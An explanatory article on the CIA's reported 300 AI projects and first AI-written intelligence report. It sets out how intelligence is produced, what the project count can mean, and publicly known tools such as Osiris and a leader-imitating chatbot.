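# The CIA's tests of about 300 AI projects and its first AI-written intelligence report

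## How the CIA produces intelligence reports, and where AI can enter

On 9 April 2026, Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. He also said that it had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

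The CIA says it collects foreign intelligence, analyses it for the president and other policymakers, and conducts covert action when the president directs it to. It does not recommend policy. An analyst may write that a foreign government will probably test a missile this year, but others decide how to respond. Other agencies do much of the technical collection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the National Security Agency handles signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals), and the National Reconnaissance Office builds and runs the satellites. The CIA specialises in recruiting foreigners who have access to secrets, and its officers often work undercover to do this.

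*AI and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst who uses the pen name Martin, describes intelligence work as delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect its missiles, so they delegate collecting and interpreting information to an intelligence service, which sends them its findings in reports.

### From a source abroad to a policymaker's desk

The Belfer Center's *Intelligence Basics*, a 2009 Harvard primer for members of Congress, illustrates human intelligence with an officer who recruits a foreign scientist to share secrets from a nuclear weapons laboratory. To see how a report is produced, suppose that this scientist hands over a ten-page memo, in his own language, about delays to a planned test.

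An intelligence report starts with a request from officials such as the president, his aides or the heads of federal agencies, according to Government Executive's *Producing Intelligence* (2003). CIA staff then plan by listing what they already know and what they still need to find out, and discussing ways to get it, according to the CIA's *Classroom briefing*, a text for schools. Collection includes recruiting sources such as scientists and reading foreign newspapers.

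Most readers can't use the memo until someone translates it. Translation and codebreaking are part of processing, the stage in which staff convert collected material into a form that analysts can use. The CIA recruits language officers for its operational side, alongside the case officers who handle sources.

Next comes triage, which means sorting the material so that people read the most relevant part first. Ten pages from one scientist would need little triage, but the same analysts may also have intercepted calls, satellite pictures, foreign broadcasts and reports from other sources, and nobody can read everything. Sorley's introductory monograph, *The Central Intelligence Agency*, describes this step as screening for what is likely to be useful, after which someone estimates how accurate each selected item probably is and how much it matters. Machines did some of this work well before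 the current wave of AI. *The Incalculable Element* (Brown, 2024) describes rudimentary machine learning and computer vision that mined large data sets from technical collection systems and spotted irregularities in overhead surveillance.

A collection management officer checks the scientist's information before it leaves the operational side of the agency in a form that others can read. The CIA's *Collection Management Officer* (2019), a job advertisement, says the officer evaluates what the Directorate of Operations has collected, so that the reporting is timely, accurate, clear and concise while protecting sources and methods. The resulting raw report describes the type of source and what it supplied, with little or no judgment about what the information means.

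An analyst in the Directorate of Analysis reads that report alongside everything else on the subject. The CIA's recruitment brochure for analysts lists the questions they must answer: what is happening, why, what might come next, and what it means for US interests. Satellite pictures might show an idle test site, which fits the memo, while an engineer in an intercepted call from the same week might promise to be ready on time, which does not fit. The analyst weighs the conflicting evidence and writes a draft, usually with the main conclusions, called key judgments, at the top.

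Other people then review the draft. Petersen (2005), in *Making the Analytic Review Process Work*, an article in the CIA's own journal, starts from the principle that finished intelligence is "a corporate product, not a personal one". Reviewers check the style, the message, and whether the draft meets the tradecraft standards, the written rules on matters such as sourcing and uncertainty. The President's Daily Brief, the classified digest that the president receives each day, is the most prominent outlet and gets the heaviest review. In The Cipher Brief's *What I Learned Writing for the President's Daily Brief*, a former contributor recalls many rounds of review and suggests that more than five rounds of edits is not unusual. By the end, according to the contributor, the article is considered the analysis of the whole intelligence community rather than of its author.

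What an analyst writes may reach the president's desk the next day, according to a CIA careers brochure. Material left out of the president's brief may appear in the World Intelligence Review, which the CIA's *Directorate of Analysis* calls the directorate's flagship product. In 2009, the Belfer Center wrote that the review went to several hundred senior officials and members of Congress each day. Readers' further questions start the process again, so an older CIA text, *Intelligence cycle*, puts policymakers' requests at both the beginning and the end.

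In practice, intelligence can reach policymakers without going through every step. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet government feared that diplomatic channels would be too slow, so it broadcast a message to Washington in Russian over Radio Moscow. The CIA's *Intelligence in a Digital World* recounts that the agency's broadcast monitors, working with British partners, picked up the message, translated it and delivered it to the White House. The message needed accurate translation and fast delivery, but it didn't need an assessment first.

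### Raw reports and finished intelligence

The Radio Moscow translation and an analyst's assessment are both intelligence, but very different kinds of text. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress as a Consumer of Intelligence Information* (2011) defines intelligence as finished once an analyst has evaluated and interpreted the raw material, combined it with other information and put it in context. Raw intelligence has had little or no evaluation, and when it comes from a person, it sometimes rests on that one person's word.

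In the scientist's case, the raw report might read, "A source with access to the laboratory provided a memo stating that managers have postponed the test until next autumn." That sentence is true if the memo says so, even if the managers were lying to their own ministry. The finished assessment might read, "The government will probably not test before next autumn, mainly because the laboratory cannot get a component that it used to import." To write that, someone has to consider whether the scientist is a plant, whether to believe the memo, how to interpret the engineer's telephone call, and how likely "probably" means.

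Raw reports and assessments can also go wrong in different ways, which matters when a machine does the writing. Anyone who has the memo and knows its language can check the raw report against it. An assessment has no single original to compare it with, so a reviewer can check each fact and still miss that the argument relies on the weakest source, or that the draft leaves out the explanation that turns out to be right.

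Officials have cited the difference as a reason to keep raw material from Congress. They told the legislature, the Congressional Research Service notes, that it would be "dangerous" for a member to make policy decisions on raw intelligence that no analyst had put into context. (Congressional staff disputed that Congress was any worse at judging such material than the executive branch.)

The phrase "intelligence report" can mean either a raw report or a finished assessment. The CIA's classroom text uses it for what officers write at the processing stage, from material such as a translated document. Government Executive uses it for the finished product that goes to policymakers. So a system that turned foreign broadcasts into raw reports would have generated an intelligence report, and so would a system that wrote the assessment of the nuclear test, though the assessment would be a much larger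 achievement.

### What a language model does

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made such drafting practical. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, or more precisely the next token, which may be only a piece of a word. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. The training software then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the word that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, many facts, and the usual structure of many kinds of text, from recipes to diplomatic cables. Developers then train it further on instructions and graded answers so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. To write, the model selects a likely next word, adds it to the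 text and predicts again.

Translation, summary and drafting all use this one operation. The training text contains many languages, often with the same content in several of them, so the most likely continuation of a Russian sentence and a request for English is the English version. For a summary, the user puts the whole document into the input, and every word of the output then depends on it. Drafting works the same way, except that the input is an analyst's notes and perhaps an earlier report as an example of the format.

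The same operation produces fluent mistakes. Training rewards likely text, which is mostly true where the training material was plentiful and consistent. The basic procedure doesn't check finished sentences against the facts. If the scientist's memo gives no new date for the test, a summary may still include one, because summaries of postponed tests usually do, and the invented date will look exactly like a real one. A translation can also drop the word "reportedly" and present a rumour as fact. Developers can make such errors rarer, for instance by having the model search a set of documents and cite the passage behind each statement. A person can then check the passage, if they have time.

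AI can enter the memo's path at several points. It can't realistically recruit the scientist, but it can translate the ten pages, rank them against the rest of the day's intake, draft the raw report, find earlier reporting that conflicts with it, write a first version of the assessment, and compare that version with the tradecraft standards. A human can check the output of the early tasks against an original, but checking the later ones takes judgment, and there the AI begins to do the analyst's thinking as well as save time.

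An officer cannot paste a secret memo into a public chatbot, because the text would travel over the internet to a company's servers. The agency needs a copy of the model on a classified network, kept apart from the public internet. The copy predicts words just as it did outside, so it still tends to invent dates. Staff must bring in and approve each new version before anyone can use it, so the copy may be older than the model on sale. It cannot look things up on the open web unless someone imports the material. It can draw on secret files that no commercial model has seen, but not every employee is allowed to read all of them. The Congressional Research Service observes that analysts often see details of sources and operations only if they need them for their work. A model that answered every user from every file would undo that rule, so the software around it has to check what each user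 may see before the model receives any text.

### The speaker, his host, and the problem of secrecy

Ellis became deputy director on 10 February 2025. According to the agency's announcement (CIA, 2025), he had served as general counsel of both the National Security Agency and the House intelligence committee, as senior director for intelligence programs at the National Security Council, and as an intelligence officer in the Navy Reserve. He speaks about AI as the CIA's second-ranking official, with authority over its policy, and nothing in his listed experience suggests that he builds or tests the systems himself.

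Ellis gave the speech in Washington at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. More than 700 people attended, according to SCSP's *AI+ Intelligence*. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) complained that managers of analysts had banned generative AI, severely limited it, or confined it to narrow uses such as summarising documents, and predicted that future systems would "transform the business of intelligence analysis". An audience at such an event wants to hear that the CIA is moving fast. That is no reason to disbelieve Ellis, but nobody there was likely to press him on how the agency counts its projects.

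Most people could not have checked the answer either. The CIA keeps its reports secret partly because a raw report that rests on one source can give that source away. The layout can also reveal secrets. A declassified CIA memorandum about unevaluated reports from 1946 to 1950 found that their substance often no longer deserved secrecy, but that entries in the standard format, such as "Place Acquired", still gave evidence of CIA operations. Congress knows more than the public, and the law requires the executive branch to keep the intelligence committees fully and currently informed. In 2011, though, the Congressional Research Service listed the methods of collecting and analysing intelligence among the things that Congress did not routinely receive. A system that drafts reports would plausibly count as such a method.

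As a result, officials can make large claims that outsiders cannot test. In September 2026 Ellis told a cybersecurity conference that the CIA's cyber teams had built the intelligence picture that let US forces find and seize Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, within four minutes of landing. *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates* (Otto, 2026) reports that he gave no details of the methods, systems or sources, and did not explain how the agency had confirmed Maduro's location. The claim may well be right, but outsiders have only his word for it.

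The evidence on AI is a little better because it is not limited to speeches. Contracts and procurement notices can show that the agency sought or paid for a tool, though they seldom show that anyone uses it or that it works. Researchers outside the agency have tried language models on similar tasks and published the errors along with the successes. They used other documents and often other models, so we cannot infer from even very good results whether the CIA's first AI-written report was accurate.

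## What Ellis said, and what the figure of 300 counts

SCSP, the summit's host, put videos online without a transcript, so the wording of Ellis's speech comes mostly from reporters. Defense One quoted several passages. Politico's article quotes others, and the blog Simple News Channel reposted it in full. The copy looks faithful, since OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies*, an item in a daily news digest, has the same headline and opening. SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit* briefly summarizes the day, and Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026) is an enthusiastic account by a technologist who heard Ellis speak.

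Ellis spent a good part of the speech on China, which he called America's top adversary. He said that China had lagged far behind the United States in technology as recently as five or ten years earlier, but that this was no longer true. According to Legal Tech Monitor, he also said that China wants to overtake the United States as the dominant AI power by 2030. He presented the CIA's use of AI partly as a response to the White House, which wants federal agencies to adopt AI quickly. He also warned against letting any single AI company constrain the agency.

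Ellis also said the CIA had doubled its foreign intelligence reporting on technology. Defense One explains that these reports concern technology abroad, in areas such as semiconductors and cloud computing. The increase doesn't imply that AI wrote any of them.

### Which projects the number includes

None of the accounts directly quotes Ellis giving the number. Politico wrote that the CIA "tested" 300 AI projects last year. Defense One wrote that the agency "had" more than 300 last year. SCSP wrote that the CIA "is already managing over 300 AI projects". Legal Tech Monitor wrote in its main text that the agency "managed" over 300 projects in 2025, but listed "300+ Active Initiatives" in a table further down.

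The verbs in the three accounts describe different things, though the difference between 300 and "more than 300" is trivial. Suppose that in 2025 the CIA tried 300 tools, dropped 200, was still trying 70 at the end of December, and had given the remaining 30 to its staff for daily work. Politico's sentence would be true because the agency tested all 300, and Defense One's would also be true. SCSP's would be false because only 100 projects would be left to manage. Anyone who took 300 to be the number of AI tools in use at the CIA would be overestimating it by a factor of ten.

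Most of the federal government has standard terms for these stages, set out in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. A use of AI is in pre-deployment while an agency is still developing or buying it. It is a pilot when staff use it in a limited test, and deployed once the agency has authorised it for its work or is actively using it. It is retired if the agency reported it the year before and has since given it up. The CIA doesn't have to use these terms, and Ellis is not reported to have used them. "Tested" fits a pilot best, but it doesn't exclude any of the four stages, because developers also test a tool long before any analyst sees it, and a deployed tool has usually been through a test.

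The two journalists' accounts deserve the most weight here, and both use the past tense. Legal Tech Monitor's account is less precise. It says automated agents are "now scanning" streams of data, whereas Defense One reported that future tools would do such sorting. Legal Tech Monitor's table also shows a 200 percent increase in technology reporting, but the same article says the CIA doubled its foreign intelligence reporting on technology, which is a 100 percent increase. Only the open-source reporting tripled. SCSP summarized the whole speech in one paragraph and counted the first AI-written report among the 300 projects, which neither journalist does. The safest reading is that the CIA had about 300 AI projects over the course of the year, some of which may have ended before Ellis spoke.

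Ellis was speaking in April 2026, so the most natural reading of "last year" is calendar 2025, and Legal Tech Monitor understood it that way. But The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which retold Politico's article, changed the phrase to "over the past year", which would run from April 2025 to April 2026. As a federal official, Ellis could also have meant fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September. The choice probably makes little difference to the size of the number, but it affects which projects the number can include. A project that began in February 2026, for example, would fall within the past twelve months but outside 2025. The date of the AI-written report is also uncertain, because Defense One's article exists in two versions. One says the report was produced "recently", while the other seems to place it in the last year too.

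### The tasks that Ellis named

Ellis said the projects were meant "to bring new capabilities to our mission". Politico gives two examples, processing large datasets and translating languages, and no other account names any further use for the 300. Both tasks come early in producing intelligence, before an analyst starts to write. If the CIA obtains a million messages from a seized server, for instance, someone has to find the few hundred relevant ones.

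The examples don't explain what most of the 300 projects do. Translation is a definite task, but it could account for two projects or a hundred. "Processing large datasets" is much vaguer. It could describe a simple program that finds duplicate names in travel records, or a language model that reads the million messages and lists every person, place and payment in them. Officials have at times called both kinds of software AI. The remaining projects could do anything from drafting assessments to scheduling meetings.

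As a separate matter, Politico reports that the CIA is trying to get AI and other advanced technology to its officers abroad, who collect secrets about foreign powers' military, political and economic activities. Ellis said the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which runs the agency's hacking operations, would be a key driver of that effort. The CIA had recently elevated the center to a mission center. According to Defense One, Ellis said that change was "paying dividends already by allowing us to deploy new tools to the field", but he did not say that the new tools used AI.

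Equipping officers abroad is harder than equipping analysts at headquarters. A translation system on a classified server in Virginia is of little use to an officer who can't safely connect to it from a hostile capital, and an officer under cover can't carry a device that would expose them in a search. No account gives a figure for this effort or for how many of the 300 projects, if any, were part of it.

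### Coworkers soon, teams of agents later

Ellis said that "within the next couple of years" the CIA would have AI coworkers in all of its analytic platforms, the software in which analysts search for material and write. He described the coworker as "a kind of classified version of generative AI" that would help with basic tasks. Defense One reported that it would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the tradecraft standards, help with triage and flag trends for people to examine. Politico reported that it would also test conclusions.

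"It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. That is easy to accept for editing but harder for key judgments, the part of an assessment that a busy reader is most likely to read. If the AI drafts a judgment that a government will probably not test a missile this year, the analyst can still reject it. But she now starts from the machine's answer and has to find reasons against it, where previously she had to work out her own. Calling this a basic task assumes that she will check the draft as carefully as she would have written it.

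Some retellings made the date firmer than Ellis did. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) and Legal Tech Monitor both changed "the next couple of years" to "within two years", which, taken literally, would set a deadline of April 2028. The word "all" is the more definite part of the forecast, because a single analytic platform without a coworker would mean the CIA had missed its target. The forecast also implies that some platforms did not yet have a coworker in April 2026, whatever the 300 projects had achieved, though others may have had one.

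Ellis predicted that within a decade the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" and that officers would manage teams of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. For example, an officer might ask for an account of a country's missile programme and have one agent search the files, another translate what the first finds, and a third look for contradictions, before reading the result. According to SCSP, the aim is to free officers from routine sifting so they can spend their time on critical thinking, mentoring and high-stakes judgment.

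Ellis also said that the agency would make sure "human beings are the ones making key decisions". This would rule out very little unless he also said which decisions are key. Requiring an officer to approve every step would satisfy it, but requiring approval of only the final report might too. Legal Tech Monitor describes the change as one from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop". In the usual sense of those terms, a person in the loop has to act before the system can go on, while a person on the loop watches and steps in when something looks wrong. If that fairly describes what Ellis has in mind, the system would make many of the decisions that people make today unless someone stepped in.

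In his main speech on technology, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, in June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe (2026) did not update the number of AI projects or mention the coworkers. He spoke of "our widespread adoption of AI" and promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He also said that a new buying process had produced nearly 400 acquisitions in six months. That figure counts purchases, and he didn't say how many involved AI, so it doesn't show that the number of AI projects had grown from 300.

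### The 137 pilots of 2017

The CIA had given a similar count once before. Nextgov's *What the CIA's Tech Director Wants from AI* (2017) reports that Dawn Meyerriecks, then the agency's deputy director for science and technology, told a Washington conference in September 2017 that it had 137 pilot projects directly related to AI. One example was software that automatically tags objects in video so that analysts can look at the parts that matter. Another, which she said the agency had "in pockets," was the prediction of events from correlations in large amounts of data, such as signs that North Korea was about to launch something.

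As with Ellis, the accounts of her remarks differ in small ways. The Daily Herald's *Eventually robots will run the CIA, too* describes the pilots as "underway". Defense Daily's *CIA Closely Examining Artificial Intelligence* reports "more than 100 ongoing pilot projects". The news agency AFP, in the South China Morning Post's *'Human behaviour is data'*, wrote of 137 "different AI projects", many of them with developers in Silicon Valley, but did not call them pilots. The accounts agree that the CIA had these projects at the time of the speech, and most call them pilots.

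Meyerriecks counted the pilots running at one moment, while Ellis, on the safest reading, counted all those the CIA had over a whole year. A yearly total is larger than a snapshot even if nothing grows. Suppose 137 pilots are running on any given day, each lasts exactly a year, and a new one replaces each one that ends. During the year, the original 137 finish and 137 new ones begin, so the agency can truthfully say it had 274 pilots that year, which is not far from 300. Three hundred is about 2.2 times 137, which over roughly eight years would be growth of about 10 percent a year, but that estimate is unreliable because the two figures probably count different things.

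More generally, if S projects are running at any time and each lasts D years, the number that run at some point in a year is S + S/D. The answer depends heavily on D, which the CIA has never published:

| How long each pilot lasts | Running on any day | Running at some point in the year | What 300 would then mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 137 | 411 | A decline of about 27 percent |
| One year | 137 | 274 | Growth of about 9 percent |
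| Two years | 137 | about 206 | Growth of about 46 percent |

These percentages cover the whole period since 2017. If SCSP's present tense is right and the 300 projects were all running in April 2026, this problem disappears, and the number running at one time has more than doubled. But the counts may still differ in what they include, because Meyerriecks counted pilots and Ellis's "projects" may also include tools in development and tools that analysts already use every day.

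A project may also be a different size now than in 2017. Back then, software that tagged trucks in video and software that translated Arabic would normally have been separate systems, built by separate teams, and so counted as two projects. A large language model can translate Arabic, summarise the result and pull out the names. The CIA could count it as one project, as three, or as one for every office that tries it. The number could fall while the use of AI rises if the CIA counts models, or rise sharply after a single purchase if it counts offices.

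A higher count is also not clearly better. At the same summit where Ellis spoke, Major General Robert Kinney, the chief AI officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that the intelligence agencies could no longer accept siloed projects that fail to scale, according to SCSP. Three hundred projects might mean that CIA officers try many things and keep the best, or that many offices have built their own translation tools without knowing about each other's work.

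The two officials' remarks about using AI make a better comparison than their numbers. In 2017 the CIA wasn't ready to use AI to help with decisions until it better understood how the software reached its results, Defense Daily reported. Meyerriecks said the agency could not take a recommendation to the country's leaders if it came from "a process that no one understands", and she cited the president's daily brief as a case where the evidence has to be very good. In 2026 Ellis expected AI to draft key judgments on every analytic platform. Large language models are no easier to explain than the systems Meyerriecks was talking about, so the agency seems to have become more willing to use software it can't fully explain, as long as a person checks the output.

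### The lists that civilian agencies publish

Most other federal agencies must publish a list of their uses of AI each year. The combined inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported that the White House budget office published the inventory on 14 April 2026, five days after Ellis's speech, and that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the uses. The other half had either not reached a pilot or been retired (around 9 percent of all uses were retired). The CIA has not broken its 300 projects down by stage, so nobody can calculate the same share for them, and it would be wrong to assume that it is either about half or close to the whole.

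Even with a published list, growth is hard to measure. Government Executive reported that the total had risen by 105 percent in a year, from 1,757 to 3,611. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put the rise at nearly 70 percent, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* put it at 69 percent. All three used the same total for 2025, but the 2024 figure started at around 1,700 and later reached 2,133 in an updated list, as FedScoop noted in another article. The increase from 2,133 to 3,611 is 69 percent.

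NASA listed 18 uses of AI for 2024 and 425 for 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that there had been no major change in the agency's strategy or in its actual use of AI. NASA had begun to include research and development that it had previously left out. A similar change in what the CIA counts could easily account for the whole difference between 137 and 300.

The rules for common office tasks have the opposite effect. The Office of Management and Budget lists twenty widespread uses, such as drafting documents and summarising long reports, and an agency may report each of these once even if many of its offices do it. A senior official at the budget office told a conference covered by FedScoop that more than three quarters of the large federal agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. A chatbot that 10,000 people use to write first drafts may therefore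 add one line to an inventory, the same as a research prototype that three engineers use. The AI coworker Ellis described, which might change the daily work of every CIA analyst, could likewise count as one project out of 300.

The published entries are still far more informative than a total. An agency has to name each use and describe the problem it should solve and what the system produces. The form also covers the stage of development, the date a pilot or full use began, whether a vendor supplied the system, and the data the agency used to train or evaluate it. For deployed uses with a high impact on people, the agency must also say whether it tested the system beforehand, whether anyone independently reviewed it, and whether it keeps monitoring the results. Not every use needs an answer to every question.

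The CIA doesn't have to submit or publish an inventory of its AI. The duty to keep inventories comes from the Advancing American AI Act, the first Trump administration's Executive Order 13960 (2020), and a memorandum that the budget office issued in April 2025. The budget office's instructions for 2025 required every agency "except for the Department of Defense and elements of the Intelligence Community" to submit an inventory and then publish it. The CIA is one of those elements. The instructions also exclude any AI used within the intelligence community, so the State Department, for instance, can leave out the tools of its own intelligence bureau.

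The CIA's exemption is wider than the Pentagon's. Federal agencies can waive some of the required safety practices for a particular AI system, for example if following them would interfere with critical work, but they must report the waiver and publish a summary of the reasons. This requirement applies to the Department of Defense, even though it doesn't have to publish an inventory, but not to the intelligence agencies. The CIA may still publish a list or a breakdown under these exemptions, though the rules on classified information would limit what it could include.

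The civilian inventories have many faults. Agencies report on themselves, and Brookings found that some offices are unsure what to report and in how much detail. But outsiders can at least spot oddities in them. FedScoop reported that the FBI's use of Amazon's Rekognition, a system that analyses images, appeared in the inventory for 2023 but was missing from the Justice Department's inventory for 2024. If the CIA dropped a translation system after a year of bad results, or stopped counting it, outsiders couldn't tell from the figure of 300.

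Ellis is not reported to have named any of the 300 projects, the AI models behind them or the companies that supplied them. The accounts of the speech also contain no costs, so the projects could range from two people trying software the agency already owned to contracts worth many millions of dollars. The form for the civilian inventories has no question about cost either. There is no figure for how many projects succeeded, how many the CIA abandoned or how many it was still testing at the end of the year.

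It is also unclear what the CIA counted as testing a project. To test a translation system properly, the agency could run it on several hundred documents that its linguists had already translated, then have other linguists count the errors in both versions without knowing which was the machine's. It could also give twenty officers the system for a month and ask whether they liked it. Officers might well like a system that writes smooth English, even if it occasionally reverses a sentence's meaning by leaving out the word "not". Both are tests, but only the first would show how often the system makes mistakes.

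The CIA has good reasons to keep much of this secret. Naming the languages it had built translation tools for would tell other governments whose communications it was reading in bulk, and naming its models would help anyone looking for their weaknesses. These reasons are much weaker for totals. It is hard to see what a foreign intelligence service would gain from learning, for example, that the CIA had abandoned 120 of its 300 projects or put 40 into daily use.

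## CIA tools for data processing and translation that are publicly known

CIA officials had discussed some of the agency's AI tools in public before Ellis gave his figure of 300. They have said most about Osiris, which summarises foreign news and other open-source material. They have also confirmed a chatbot that imitates foreign leaders, and described work such as translation without naming the software. In these statements, officials did not identify any tool as one of the 300 projects. Osiris and the leader chatbot were both in service by January 2025, so the figure probably excludes them if it covers only new trials, but includes them if it covers all the AI the CIA was running that year.

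### Osiris

The CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which gathers foreign newspapers, broadcasts and other publicly or commercially available material, developed Osiris to help analysts cope with more text than they can read. Osiris reached initial operational capability in 2023, meaning its first users could do real work with it, according to *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence* (Pulju, 2024), an article in the CIA's journal. By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it, according to *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024).

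Osiris writes annotated summaries and has a chatbot that answers questions about the material. For example, an analyst might read a summary of a week's Iranian press coverage of fuel prices, then ask which provincial papers had mentioned queues. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, told Bajak that analysts must be able to establish the origin of information "with absolute certainty".

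Mulchandani would not name the companies behind Osiris, but he said it used several commercial models. In SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, an Associated Press interview, he added that the CIA was evaluating and using practically all the leading language models because they kept overtaking one another. Osiris may therefore run on quite different models in 2026 than it did in 2024, and an analyst's experience with the old version is weak evidence of how well the new one works.

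The language model is the last part of the system. Ewbank, who ran the CIA's digital directorate from 2019 to early 2024, later wrote in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that the material Osiris summarises is "itself the result of AI-powered workflows". Mulchandani likewise said that the CIA uses other AI tools on huge amounts of foreign-language content, including video. If an Osiris summary gets a minister's name wrong, the language model may have copied the mistake from a bad transcript.

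Ewbank also stresses that Osiris "does not produce analytic products". She says it helps specialists make sense of large amounts of material, and that they can use the chatbot to question their assumptions or explore alternatives. That distinction is reasonable, but a summary of 500 articles has to leave things out, and an analyst who never opens the articles relies on the software's selection. None of these accounts connects Osiris with the AI-written report that Ellis disclosed.

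Pulju describes a June 2024 round table at which Jason Barrett, who oversaw open-source work for the intelligence community, said open-source material could satisfy 60 to 70 percent of US intelligence requirements. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency's open-source centre thought the share might be as high as 80 percent. Emily Harding, of the think tank CSIS, wanted the agencies to use tools like Osiris more to summarise, translate and distribute such material. Randy Nixon, then director of the Open Source Enterprise, pointed out that much of the most useful public information was still in print or on radio and television. Someone has to scan or transcribe it before a language model can summarise it.

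Osiris apparently remained in use in April 2026. Describing a panel at the summit where Ellis spoke, SCSP says that analysts use tools like Osiris to assemble datasets and find what is missing from public disclosures, on subjects such as critical minerals. The panel included Nixon, by then an executive at Janes, a defence information company.

It is less clear which part of the CIA now runs the tool. The Federation of American Scientists' *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)* records that the office joined the new Directorate of Digital Innovation in 2015. In June 2026, Ratcliffe said he had turned this directorate into a Directorate of Mission Systems without any open-source duties, but he did not say where those duties had gone.

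In November 2026 the CIA and at least two other agencies discovered that hackers had broken into an open-source analysis system, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. People familiar with the breach said it had not put classified material at risk. Some of them believed the hackers had used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released earlier that year, but investigators did not know who was responsible. Nobody has publicly named the system, so it is unclear whether it was Osiris.

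The breach shows why a tool that holds no secrets can still be worth attacking. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, who said that analysts' searches would reveal American intelligence priorities and blind spots. He added that such systems are hard to protect because they have to stay open to the public internet. A breach of a chatbot could reveal more, because people tend to type fuller questions into one than into a search box. For example, "Could the cranes at Port Sudan unload a tank?" reveals much more about an analyst's interests than a search for "Port Sudan cranes" does.

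### Generative AI on classified networks

When Bajak asked in 2024 whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on its classified networks, Mulchandani declined to answer. Osiris was the only large-scale use of a language model the agency had disclosed.

In April 2025 Lakshmi Raman, then director of the CIA's Office of Artificial Intelligence, told a conference at Vanderbilt University that the agency had deployed generative AI on its top-secret systems. According to The Washington Times (2025), she said analysts used it to summarise and search material, generate ideas, and produce "counter-assumptions to their arguments". For instance, if an analyst believes a government has delayed a missile test because it lacks a component, the model might generate the alternative explanation that the government wants to avoid a dispute before an election.

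A wrong suggestion of this kind wastes a few minutes of the analyst's time, but a wrong date in a summary is more dangerous because she may pass it on without noticing. Mulchandani had made a similar point when he compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend", who can push people towards unusual ideas but shouldn't design an aeroplane. But he also told SecurityWeek that the CIA mainly used language models for summarising, where accuracy matters. He relied on analysts to go back to the specifics.

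Raman's office had also built a central platform for deploying AI models and a searchable collection of tools and datasets, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security*. An office that needed to translate Persian documents could then look for an existing tool before commissioning a new one.

Ellis gave a similar list in a July 2025 interview with The Washington Times (2025). He said that AI helped analysts digest large volumes of information, sped up translation and helped operations officers plan their activities. He also said that the CIA had its own AI and was "bringing models onto the high side", meaning its classified networks. He did not name any products, but this is probably the best public description of what the agency was doing with AI in the year covered by his figure of 300. He warned that employees who didn't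 use the models in their daily work would not succeed at the CIA, which gives them a strong reason to use the tools whether or not the tools are good.

Legal restrictions, as well as secrecy, limit what a model on a classified network can search. Mulchandani told SecurityWeek that in many cases the CIA keeps sets of data apart for legal reasons. A search tool that works on each of two collections might therefore be unable to search both at once, even for an analyst with every clearance.

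### Triage, transcription and translation

The CIA used AI for translation before it had chatbots. Linda Weissgold, who retired as head of analysis in 2023, told Bajak that in her time the agency also used it to alert analysts at night or on weekends when something important might have happened. The alerts could only prompt analysts to come in and look, because a description of the event would be classified.

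In June 2024 Raman told a conference that the CIA used AI extensively for triage and for the open-source collection it does for other agencies, MeriTalk reported. Ewbank says the CIA uses AI for triage, translation and transcription, and cites Osiris as the most vivid example. William Burns, the CIA director until January 2025, said that new tools had also helped analysts process information the agency had acquired secretly.

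Many officials have described these uses over several years and under two administrations, so there is little reason to doubt them. But the officials have not given any measure of the tools' quality. Nobody has said which languages the tools handle, how many words they get wrong, or how often a human linguist checks the result. Mulchandani called Osiris "an absolute home run", but he was chief technology officer of the CIA, which built it.

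Ewbank also writes that AI can help identify people who might make good sources and work out the daily habits of someone the agency hopes to recruit, but she does not say that any particular CIA tool does either.

### The chatbot that imitates foreign leaders

In January 2025 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spent the previous two years developing a tool that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) reprints the article. The chatbot helps with the profiles that CIA analysts have long written, from secret reporting and public information, to predict how leaders will behave. Mulchandani praised it as an application that the agency had put into production quickly and cheaply.

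The CIA has not explained how the chatbot works. The simplest way to build one would be to give a language model a leader's speeches, interviews and biography, along with any secret reporting the user is cleared to see, and tell it to answer as that leader would. An analyst could then ask, for example, how a president would react if the United States froze his central bank's reserves.

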